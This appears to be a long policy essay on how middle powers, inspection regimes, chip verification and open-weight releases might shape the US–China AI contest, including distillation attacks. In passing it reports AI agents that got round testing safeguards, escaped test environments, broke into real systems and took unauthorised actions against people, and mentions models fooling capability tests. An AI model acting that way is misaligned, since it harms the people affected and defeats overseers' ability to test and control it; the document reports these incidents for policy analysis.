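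Tran concludes that these countries turned uncertainty into influence over how the world governs AI, but does not claim that they planned it. Tran acknowledges that the study leaves out the European Union and the Emirates. The study also includes no country that tried to swing and failed, so it cannot show how often the method works. It is hard to tell whether others adopted India's language because of its diplomacy or because they already agreed.

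The Korean case is the weakest. Tran counts it as a success that Seoul won top-tier status under an American rule on AI chip exports in early 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May. Tran does warn that the waivers for two Korean companies were fragile. The Commerce Department revoked them in August and later allowed shipments under yearly approvals. Seoul had won the companies time, but only for as long as Washington allowed. It did not use its memory chips to influence which side led in AI, and Tran's account gives no sign that it wanted to.

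### More capacity, or better use of other people's AI

If middle powers cannot convincingly threaten to leave because they have no alternative, they could build one. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and keep control of how they use the results. The aim is to have enough capacity and choice to make dependence bearable, rather than to match either superpower. The best opening is in AI for machines and factories, especially in hospitals, power grids and railways. Buyers there may refuse a Chinese controller at any price, and American suppliers are less entrenched than in office software.

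The plan would depend mainly on public purchasing. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, while the public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" comes to at most 10 billion. If governments committed even a small share of their purchasing in advance, they would give a new supplier more reliable income than any available subsidy.

Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much that the American technology industry cannot do without, but Brookings advises them not to use this as leverage, since that would bring on the confrontation they want to avoid. Yet it also expects Washington to resist even a coalition that follows this advice, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts or by using security ties to discourage members. The coalition would then need some response other than restraint. It would also remain exposed to American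 pressure for years. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is to be the coalition's starting point, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export law. The first European gigafactories will probably not open until the middle of 2028.

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher, has argued for a far bigger project, a joint frontier developer for a group of allied democracies. In an interview published by Reed, he estimated that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about 18 per cent of the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to invest in 2026. Those companies don't spend all of that money on training models, so the project might be less outmatched than this comparison implies. Leicht expects the United States to try to stop it with tariffs or by blocking chips, and thinks the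 members would have to threaten their own exports of chipmaking equipment in reply. This plan therefore also depends on Forethought's unthinkable threat, and the members would have to make it earlier.

Leicht has also made a more modest case with Dean Ball, who has advised the Trump White House on AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should stop worrying about a contest they were never going to win and concentrate on using frontier AI in their governments and economies. In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, they warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". They still want middle powers to secure their access through contracts and technical arrangements, and to find a bottleneck in the AI economy valuable enough to sustain them.

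Adopting the best available AI is probably good advice for a country that wants to be prosperous, but it does nothing for the balance among competing developers and may harm it. Money that a middle power spends on the best AI goes mostly to the leading developers, who use it to train the next model. Each new adopter makes the front-runner a little stronger and becomes a little more dependent on it.

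Several other proposals lie between these. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, suggests a partnership of India, France and Japan that could credibly threaten to move to open-weight models or European chip designs if the United States restricted access. This threat is more believable than a threat to turn to China, because no country would have to change allies to carry it out. It is also weaker, because the United States would lose customers but China would not gain any chipmaking machines. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise prefers small groups with complementary strengths to national attempts at independence.

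### Dependence, rivalry and protection

The Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman argued against the whole idea in November, after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia had met in Shenzhen. His column, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026; full text in Spanish in the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda), criticizes Mark Carney. Since his speech at Davos in January, the Canadian prime minister has urged middle powers to act together against the great powers. Rachman grants that middle powers have had successes. European countries replaced American funding for Ukraine, and Britain, Japan and Italy are building a fighter aircraft together. But he thinks technology, energy and diplomacy will keep them dependent.

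In technology, he compares Mistral with Anthropic. Mistral, the French company often described as Europe's leading AI developer, was recently valued at about $24 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than sixty times as much, when it went public in November. At that price, one per cent of Anthropic costs $15 billion, so buying enough shares to influence the company, as Forethought suggests, would take a large part of even a rich country's savings.

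Energy dependence also makes it risky for middle powers to swing between the United States and China. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have made Europe rely more on American oil and gas. It could escape that reliance by moving to renewable power, but China is the main producer of solar panels, batteries, wind turbines and rare-earth minerals. A country that swung towards either superpower would give the other a reason to cut off supplies.

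Diplomacy may be the hardest of the three to fix. Rachman describes European governments seeking a place in talks on Ukraine with a delegation from five countries, the European Commission and the European Council, while the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine each have one president speaking for them. Japan and South Korea have long had difficult relations, and India would object to being called a middle power.

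Part of this objection does not apply to the chip suppliers, which would not need all of Carney's middle powers to agree. The Netherlands could cut off the supply of the most advanced chipmaking machines by itself. But a country that acts alone faces all the retaliation and loses orders to foreign competitors. If South Korea withheld memory chips, the American company Micron could raise its prices. The few governments that control important chip supplies would have to act together and promise not to profit from one another's restrictions. Brookings reports unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer between Japan and South Korea, and says EU members are still competing to host the computers.

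Security guarantees matter more. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and many more in Japan, arms Taiwan, and leads the alliance that protects the Netherlands. Chatham House accepts that aligning with one superpower can be the most rational choice for a state facing an acute threat, even though a junior partner has little room to maneuver if its protector's priorities change. In the earlier example, protection and trade were worth 30 to the supplier country, but for Taiwan their value is closer to that of everything it has.

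The reply is that allies value American protection only as far as they trust the promise behind it. Rachman noted that while Trump was in Shenzhen he called Vladimir Putin his friend, and that he attacked Canada when he got home. If allied governments come to doubt that American soldiers would fight for them, they lose less by defying Washington, and their threat to switch becomes easier to believe. Losing confidence in American protection would still be a terrible way to gain leverage. Beijing's promises would also have to look better than Washington's, and they do not look better to Tokyo or Taipei.

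Whether middle powers would swing also depends on what they want. Under Forethought's plan, they would turn to China if the United States denied them access. But the first stage of the plan does not call for them to change sides if the United States grants access and then pulls too far ahead to catch. Kazakhstan and Indonesia want investment from both superpowers, and South Korea wanted waivers; each government sought better terms for itself. Britain was self-interested too, but its interest lay in opposing whichever continental country was strongest. A middle power that mainly wants good AI has a reason to stay close to the leader.

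Middle powers do gain something from a level contest between the United States and China. According to the plan, as customers they would want several AI companies competing to sell to them cheaply. Two rival superpowers will also court them harder than one victor would. But if China took the lead, Japan, Taiwan and the Europeans would very likely back the United States as fully as they could. This follows from Walt's view that states respond to threats, since China threatens them more than the United States does. They would balance against China and bandwagon with the United States, so the Americans have little reason to fear a coalition against them if they pull further ahead.

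A government that wanted to hold the balance would have to tie its export licences to the size of the leader's advantage, loosening them for the side falling behind and tightening them for the side ahead. It would have to publish the rule in advance and apply it even to an ally. The boldest existing plan ties licences to access instead, and its author doubts that any politician could say so publicly.

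## Could countries outside the race restrain it by rules and inspection instead?

A government that loosens export licences for the weaker side and tightens them for the stronger one has joined the race. It could instead ask for one limit on all developers, and for inspectors to check that they keep to it. In autumn 2026, some thirty countries asked for something like this. Most of them could not threaten anyone's chip supply.

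### Joining a side and setting a limit

A balancer adds its strength to the weaker side, so it needs enough strength to affect the outcome. An inspector checks whether both sides are keeping to a limit that a rule-maker has set, without strengthening either. It needs access to the competitors' models, computers and records, so either the competitors must consent or a government with authority over them must compel them.

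In the earlier example with strengths of 52, 33 and 15, the weakest actor could not stop the leader even by joining the second. But a limit of 52 on every actor could stop the leader from advancing and let the second catch up. Even an inspector with no strength could check that the actors kept to the limit, if the leader let it in.

The leader has the least reason to let inspectors in. A limit set at the frontier stops the leader at once and leaves everyone else free to grow, so a fast-growing rival would catch up within months, as it would if a supplier cut off the leader's chips. A rule that treats everyone alike can therefore help rivals just as a balancer would. The leader might still accept the limit if it feared the technology more than it feared its rivals, or if it expected to lose its lead anyway.

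In other respects, inspection is easier than holding the balance. An inspector only has to judge whether each competitor is below the limit, and never has to change sides or work out who is ahead. Nobody has to fear an inspector as William of Orange's allies had reason to fear him. Even Norway or Singapore, which could not hold the balance, could carry out inspections.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

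On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The signatories wanted mandatory testing of models before release, and wanted companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted members of the United Nations to consider setting up an institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once models passed certain capability levels.

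Such an institution would be the inspector, but with limited power. It could call a meeting but not stop a training run. The call's 22 signatories at launch were leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. Kazakhstan, which already belonged to both the American and the Chinese groups, also signed. Of the four governments whose power to refuse chip licences matters most, only the Netherlands signed.

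Thirty countries supported the call by 22 October, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries met online six days later. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the United States and China were not among the signatories. Hakan Fidan, the Turkish foreign minister, wanted countries to recognise one another's safety evaluations and to open the existing network of national testing institutes to any country that wanted to join. Experts are to study safety measures and possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de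 securitate*.

Wong's pilot is the most practical of these ideas because it needs little agreement. An airline that reports a near miss loses nothing to its competitors and learns from their reports. AI developers may be less forthcoming, since rivals would also learn how capable a model is from a report that it escaped its test environment.

### The Paris declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought the developers into a second attempt on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

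The developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training or while only their own staff are using it. Covering unreleased models matters because a developer might gain a decisive advantage from a model it never releases. Governments and companies jointly agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare developers.

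The promise about inspection is much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Either phrase gives a company an excuse to refuse an evaluator. Stanciuc adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

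Companies had their own reasons to sign. In June, Washington restricted foreign access to the best American models. At the G7 summit that month, AI executives proposed a forum of democratic countries to set standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as hoping such standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board cannot compel anyone either, but national regulators enforce the standards it writes. It works because the governments of the main financial centres belong to it. An AI board without Washington and Beijing would write standards for companies that its members do not regulate.

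Some of these governments also have a stake in the race. Shortly before Canada signed, Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere, which also signed. Cohere is far from the frontier, so the conflict of interest is small for now, but it would grow if the investment succeeded.

### The European Union's powers and Britain's testers

The European Union (EU) AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties on any company that sells in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself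 or through appointed experts, require changes, and order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance and strategies on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find. The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July, but the gap in binding rules and enforcement powers is too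 large for small corrections to close.

The Commission's powers are too new for a contested case to have run its course. It took two years to fine Elon Musk's platform X under a comparable law on online services. Within weeks of that fine, in December 2025, Washington barred the law's chief architect, former commissioner Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. Anton Leicht, whose plan for a joint frontier developer came up earlier, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for this sort of reason. The Commission may also lack the means to use its powers well. In a letter before the first EU summit on AI in November, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which reports the letter, adds that Hungary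 had asked for a team of security-cleared independent evaluators.

It is also unclear whether European rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues set out arguments on both sides. One is that European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and saw no point in keeping a second, laxer set, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe at little cost. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs will apply them worldwide. If that is right, the EU could set a limit for every developer that wants European customers. It would still have little or no power over a model used only inside an American laboratory, and ordering a developer out of the market would deprive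 Europeans of the model without slowing work on its successor.

Britain has almost the reverse problem. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has some of the most experienced testers in any government. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published results from tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models that the companies had shared before release. But AISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It sees what developers agree to show it, and a harsh report could make them less willing next time.

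The institute's work has still been useful. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. This also shows that testing carries its own risks. On 12 November Britain and Norway said they would explore closer work between AISI and its Norwegian equivalent, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. That would spread AISI's skills to more countries but would not give any of them a right to enter a laboratory.

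### How an inspector could check

Even an inspector with full access would need something to measure. The usual candidate is computing power, because training a frontier model takes many chips in one place.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime based on this fact. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the limit easier to get round, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

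Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 manages about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so a single chip would take about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, enough to make the building and its power supply conspicuous.

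Three things weaken the check:

- Better methods reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At those rates, 100 H100s could do the same job in 100 days after about five years, or after only 17 months.
- A few missing chips are enough. Google's five million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, which puts the total near 20 million. If a register missed 1 per cent of them, the missing chips could carry out about seven such runs at once, provided that their owners could connect them.
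- Developers are learning to split one training run among distant clusters, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring.

Barnett therefore wants chips that work only when their location can be verified. Cloud company records, customs papers, satellite images and power consumption data would help inspectors find chips that lack this feature. If states trusted none of these methods, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines had no power. That would be very expensive, because it would also end ordinary use of the chips.

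All this has to happen before anyone trains a dangerous model. A frontier model can run on a few chips, and the trained parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government that deleted its copies would have no way to prove it to a rival.

### Guarantees built into the chips

The most ambitious form of verification would fit each AI chip with a second processor, sealed with it in a tamper-resistant case. Onni Aarne and James Petrie (2025) propose this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The second processor, called a guarantee processor, could prove what the chip has been doing without revealing the owner's data. In a stricter version, it would also block work that broke agreed rules, so it would still enforce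 them on a smuggled chip.

Rival states would have to trust the device. They could design it together and justify every choice, or each bloc could build its own guarantee processor and put both beside every chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. An international body would watch the factories and take apart a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 the chance would be above 99 per cent, but with a single device it would be one in a thousand. Sampling would therefore catch a state preparing a large secret training run more easily than one trying to steal a model, because theft may require only one compromised device. Guarding against theft would require other safeguards, such as sending each buyer a random selection of devices.

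With such hardware in place, states could promise one another that AI will not upset the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to do this, several of which need only ordinary monitoring.

| What states would agree to | What could still upset the balance |
|---|---|
| Cap the size, data or compute of each model | Better algorithms, which the state with the most compute can use its AI to find |
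| Cap each state's data-centre compute | Better algorithms again, and chips that nobody declared |
| Cap what models can do in tests | A developer that learns to fool the tests, or a state that runs many more copies |
| Share access to the best models | A leader that stops sharing, unless a trusted third party can force it |
| Let each bloc veto the others' compute or new training runs | A leader that refuses to give rivals the switch |
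| Do all frontier work in one joint project | Secret work outside the project |
| Keep armed forces near their present size | Gains in hacking, strategy or persuasion that need no new weapons |

The mutual veto would change the position of outsiders most. In its simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding a licence that their chips need to keep working. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto rarely, mainly to make the leader slow down or share its technology. If Europe or a group of middle powers held a veto, it could stop a leader without matching its economic strength, and would have something like the influence that geography and trade gave Britain. But the United States, which has most of the chips, would have to grant it that veto.

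Aarne and Petrie see the same difficulty in all the stronger guarantees, because the leading state would have to give up an enormous advantage. They expect it to prefer a narrower promise not to undermine others' nuclear deterrents or threaten their sovereignty. That promise would protect lagging states from foreseeable weapons. But by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, they would be far behind in wealth and technology, with little left to bargain with. They therefore have good reason to demand the stronger guarantee early, though the leader has good reason to stall.

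The proposal is persuasive about what chips could one day be used to prove, but much less so about why the leader would buy them. It would also take years. Barnett describes chip monitoring as a field of prototypes and demonstrations that do not yet withstand attacks by a state. If compute kept growing 3.3 times a year once a trusted design existed, new chips would make up 70 per cent of total compute after one year and 91 per cent after two. But there would be as many old chips as before, enough for hundreds of runs of 10^26 operations.

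### Who acts on the inspector's report?

Aarne and Petrie say that verification works only if somebody can punish a state that breaks the rules or refuses to be checked. North Korea's nuclear program supports their claim. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job, since everyone knew what their expulsion meant, but the agency could not stop North Korea, and the governments that might have stopped it did not.

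Barnett's precedent is more hopeful. Under the START treaties, Washington and Moscow agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. But they inspected each other's missile bases themselves, without neutral inspectors, and either could resume building missiles if the other cheated. Such an agreement needs two frightened rivals of similar strength. If one is far ahead in AI, the other's threat to resume the race would be a weak deterrent.

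Countries outside the race could supply some of the power to enforce rules themselves. The Netherlands might license ASML's machines only to chipmakers whose products carry location checks, and Japan could do the same with its equipment. Every customer would face the same condition, so neither country would have to change sides. The condition would still anger Washington if it exposed American data centres to foreign inspectors. ASML depends on American components, including light sources from San Diego, so Washington could respond with its own controls.

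An inspector that can't enforce anything can still do some good. Shared incident reports would help developers fix faults that none of them wants, and published tests would help buyers, and any actor trying to hold the balance, see who is ahead. Both need only the developers' goodwill, but a limit that took away the leader's advantage would in practice need the consent of the American and Chinese governments.

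### When would it be too late?

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and much more efficient kinds of AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive without human help. A treaty cannot remove knowledge or a model that already exists. Six more would be difficult to undo, including the spread of untracked chips and a society so dependent on AI that voters resist any limit.

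Barnett thinks the remaining four are reversible: tampering with chip monitors, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to admit inspectors, and the lack of a credible threat against cheats. Three of the four are political. A government can quickly change its mind about inspectors, perhaps after a frightening accident, but by then the chips may have scattered and a dangerous model may exist. Nobody can predict when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early by recording where chips are, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring developers to report their models' abilities, and opening talks between the United States and China.

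Someone who doubts how dangerous the next models will be could still accept much of this, since a register of chips is a small burden compared with a halt. The advice on chip production is harder for middle powers to accept. It would leave them dependent on the few countries that make chips now, and Barnett also recommends that small buyers rent computing power from large cloud companies rather than own chips. A country that followed this advice would make a future treaty easier to enforce, but in the meantime Washington could more easily cut off its access to computing power.

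Inspection also conflicts with attempts to swing between the superpowers. The regime Barnett describes depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, with each bringing in its allies. Each country that belonged to neither side, or to both, would be another government the two would have to persuade separately before they could be sure that nobody was hiding chips.

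## Do open-weight releases keep the contest level?

An inspector needs the leading developer's consent, or a government strong enough to compel it, but a developer can publish the weights (trained parameters) of its own model without either. In 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies. None of these companies claims to hold a balance, but if each release brings the rest of the field closer to the leader, the contest might stay fairly level without a balancer.

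### How a release changes the contest

Publishing a model sets a minimum strength for every developer that can use it. Suppose the three developers have strengths of 52, 33 and 15, where strength means the quality of the best model each can use. If somebody publishes a model of quality 45, the second and third developers rise to 45 the same day. The leader stays at 52, and its lead over the second falls from 19 to 7. The publisher does not have to decide whom to help. It also cannot help anyone too much, because downloading the model does not by itself raise a developer above the published level. To narrow the leader's lead, though, the published model must be better than the second developer's. A model of quality 30 would help the third developer but leave the gap between the first two unchanged.

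A release also limits what the leader can charge. Suppose a customer gains $10 when the leading model does a task and $6 when a free model does it, and the free model costs $1 to run. The free model leaves the customer $5 better off, so the leader cannot charge more than $5. If a new open model raises the $6 to $9 at the same running cost, the leader's limit falls to $2. The leader's sales partly fund its next model, so the release weakens the leader a little as well as helping its rivals.

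Open models have taken a good deal of business this way. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. These figures probably overstate the change, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and the figures count text processed rather than money spent. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the jobs that took Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. Investors still valued Anthropic very highly when it went public in November, with both models on the market, so cheaper competition has not yet cut the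 leaders off from capital.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a publisher that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the power to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. This permanence also makes the help dependable. In June the American government turned off Anthropic's best models in an evening, but it could not do that to a model already stored on thousands of disks.

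### Can a publisher hold the balance?

Anyone can use an open-weight release, but it raises only developers whose models are weaker than the published one, so it always favours the weak, as a balancer should. Britain, however, could take its army home, which gave its allies a reason to keep their aims moderate. A company that has published its model has no such leverage, because everyone already has the model, including whoever may try to dominate next, and the recipients owe the company nothing.

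A developer that publishes its models' weights still controls its next release. It could announce that it would publish its best model whenever the leader's advantage passed a certain size, and that threat might restrain the leader. But for the threat to have any effect, the developer would need a model close to the frontier, which would make it one of the competitors. Publishers that are not trying to win, such as Nvidia, tend to have weaker models. Amazon published the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. By one index, a closed model had reached Ergo's score nearly six months earlier.

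An open-weight release levels the contest, but it isn't an act of balancing, and its publisher is not much like Britain in the European balance of power. Releases could still have some of the same effects as a balancer if open models stay close enough to the most capable models.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the distance as a lag, meaning how long an open model takes to match what the best closed model could already do. It is the time version of what Winter-Levy and colleagues called the frontier premium. Epoch AI estimated the lag in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for hacking alone. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek's strongest model in April. The newest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

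| Source and date | What it compared with earlier closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | The best open model on each day, on many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
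| Raschka, 3 December | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index | 3 months |

Much of the variation comes from method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data. It counted the open model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This test is generous to open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But their margins of error overlap widely, so the test could treat the two as equal.

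The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's central estimate to be higher. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

CAISI's estimate of the lag is the longest, and the choice of benchmarks helps explain why. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked as good as American models that were two months old. On tests that CAISI chose in advance, including some that are not public, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition, against 100 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, it scored 46 per cent against GPT-5.5's 79.

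Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and those who publish weights seem to do so more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version.

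AISI tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that call for ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the long attack. In 2025, open models lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

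Early evidence suggested that open-weight releases had not kept the contest level by the summer. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. CAISI gave this result a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark.

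Raschka's estimate of three months is the newest and the most favorable to open-weight models. He uses a public index, and his figure depends on the day he measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. For general ability, a lag of about six months is probably more accurate. Epoch AI's stricter test gives that figure, and CAISI found GLM-5.2, published in June, about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December.

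### What the lag leaves out

A benchmark score measures one copy of a model, but developers differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Alibaba's largest open model, a version of Qwen 3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of fifteen Nvidia H100 chips. A university or a small government could afford fifteen chips, but not the thousands needed to serve a country or to set the model to work on research.

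Suppose two developers have the same open model, but one has five times as much computing power. That developer can run five times as many copies, or give each copy five times as long to think. Open releases therefore level the contest more when one good answer is enough, as in finding a flaw in a program, than when results depend on the amount of work done. Publishing weights also doesn't relieve China's shortage of chips.

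The lag also excludes the leaders' unreleased models. Epoch AI and Raschka compare open models with closed ones that the public could use, and both note that developers may have had better models in private. Anthropic showed Mythos to selected organisations before the public had anything similar. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, the published lag could stay at three months while the real one grew without anyone outside the company knowing.

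### Copying the leader

Some trailing developers may be staying close to the leaders by distilling their models, that is, by training on the models' outputs. Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and claimed that distillation was the core of their strategy.

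The copiers mostly want the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because the reasoning shows each step. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes a laboratory that sent Claude 12,000 requests, each with a different trick to extract that reasoning.

Distillation can shorten a lag but not remove it. The follower has to wait for the leader's model, collect its answers and then train on them, so it is always at least one round behind. It also learns only from the answers it can get. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking, since American developers block many hacking requests. And the follower depends on the leader continuing to sell access.

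Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusers' figures do not measure its contribution. The accusers also have an interest in saying that their rivals could not have succeeded alone. Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. DeepSeek has said that its R1 model did not learn from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though its web training data contained some AI-generated text.

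Leading developers have responded by hiding more. OpenAI has concealed its models' full reasoning since 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that new methods cut the data that copiers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Anthropic says the defences cost it significant revenue. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it admits that it has not yet seen a really sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new methods.

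One company's defences can also push copiers towards another company's models. Anthropic says that when its safeguards disrupted Zhipu's attempt to distil Claude Fable 5, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and a model from a different developer. To stop this kind of copying, every company with a strong model would have to give up some paying customers, and the companies in second or third place need that money most.

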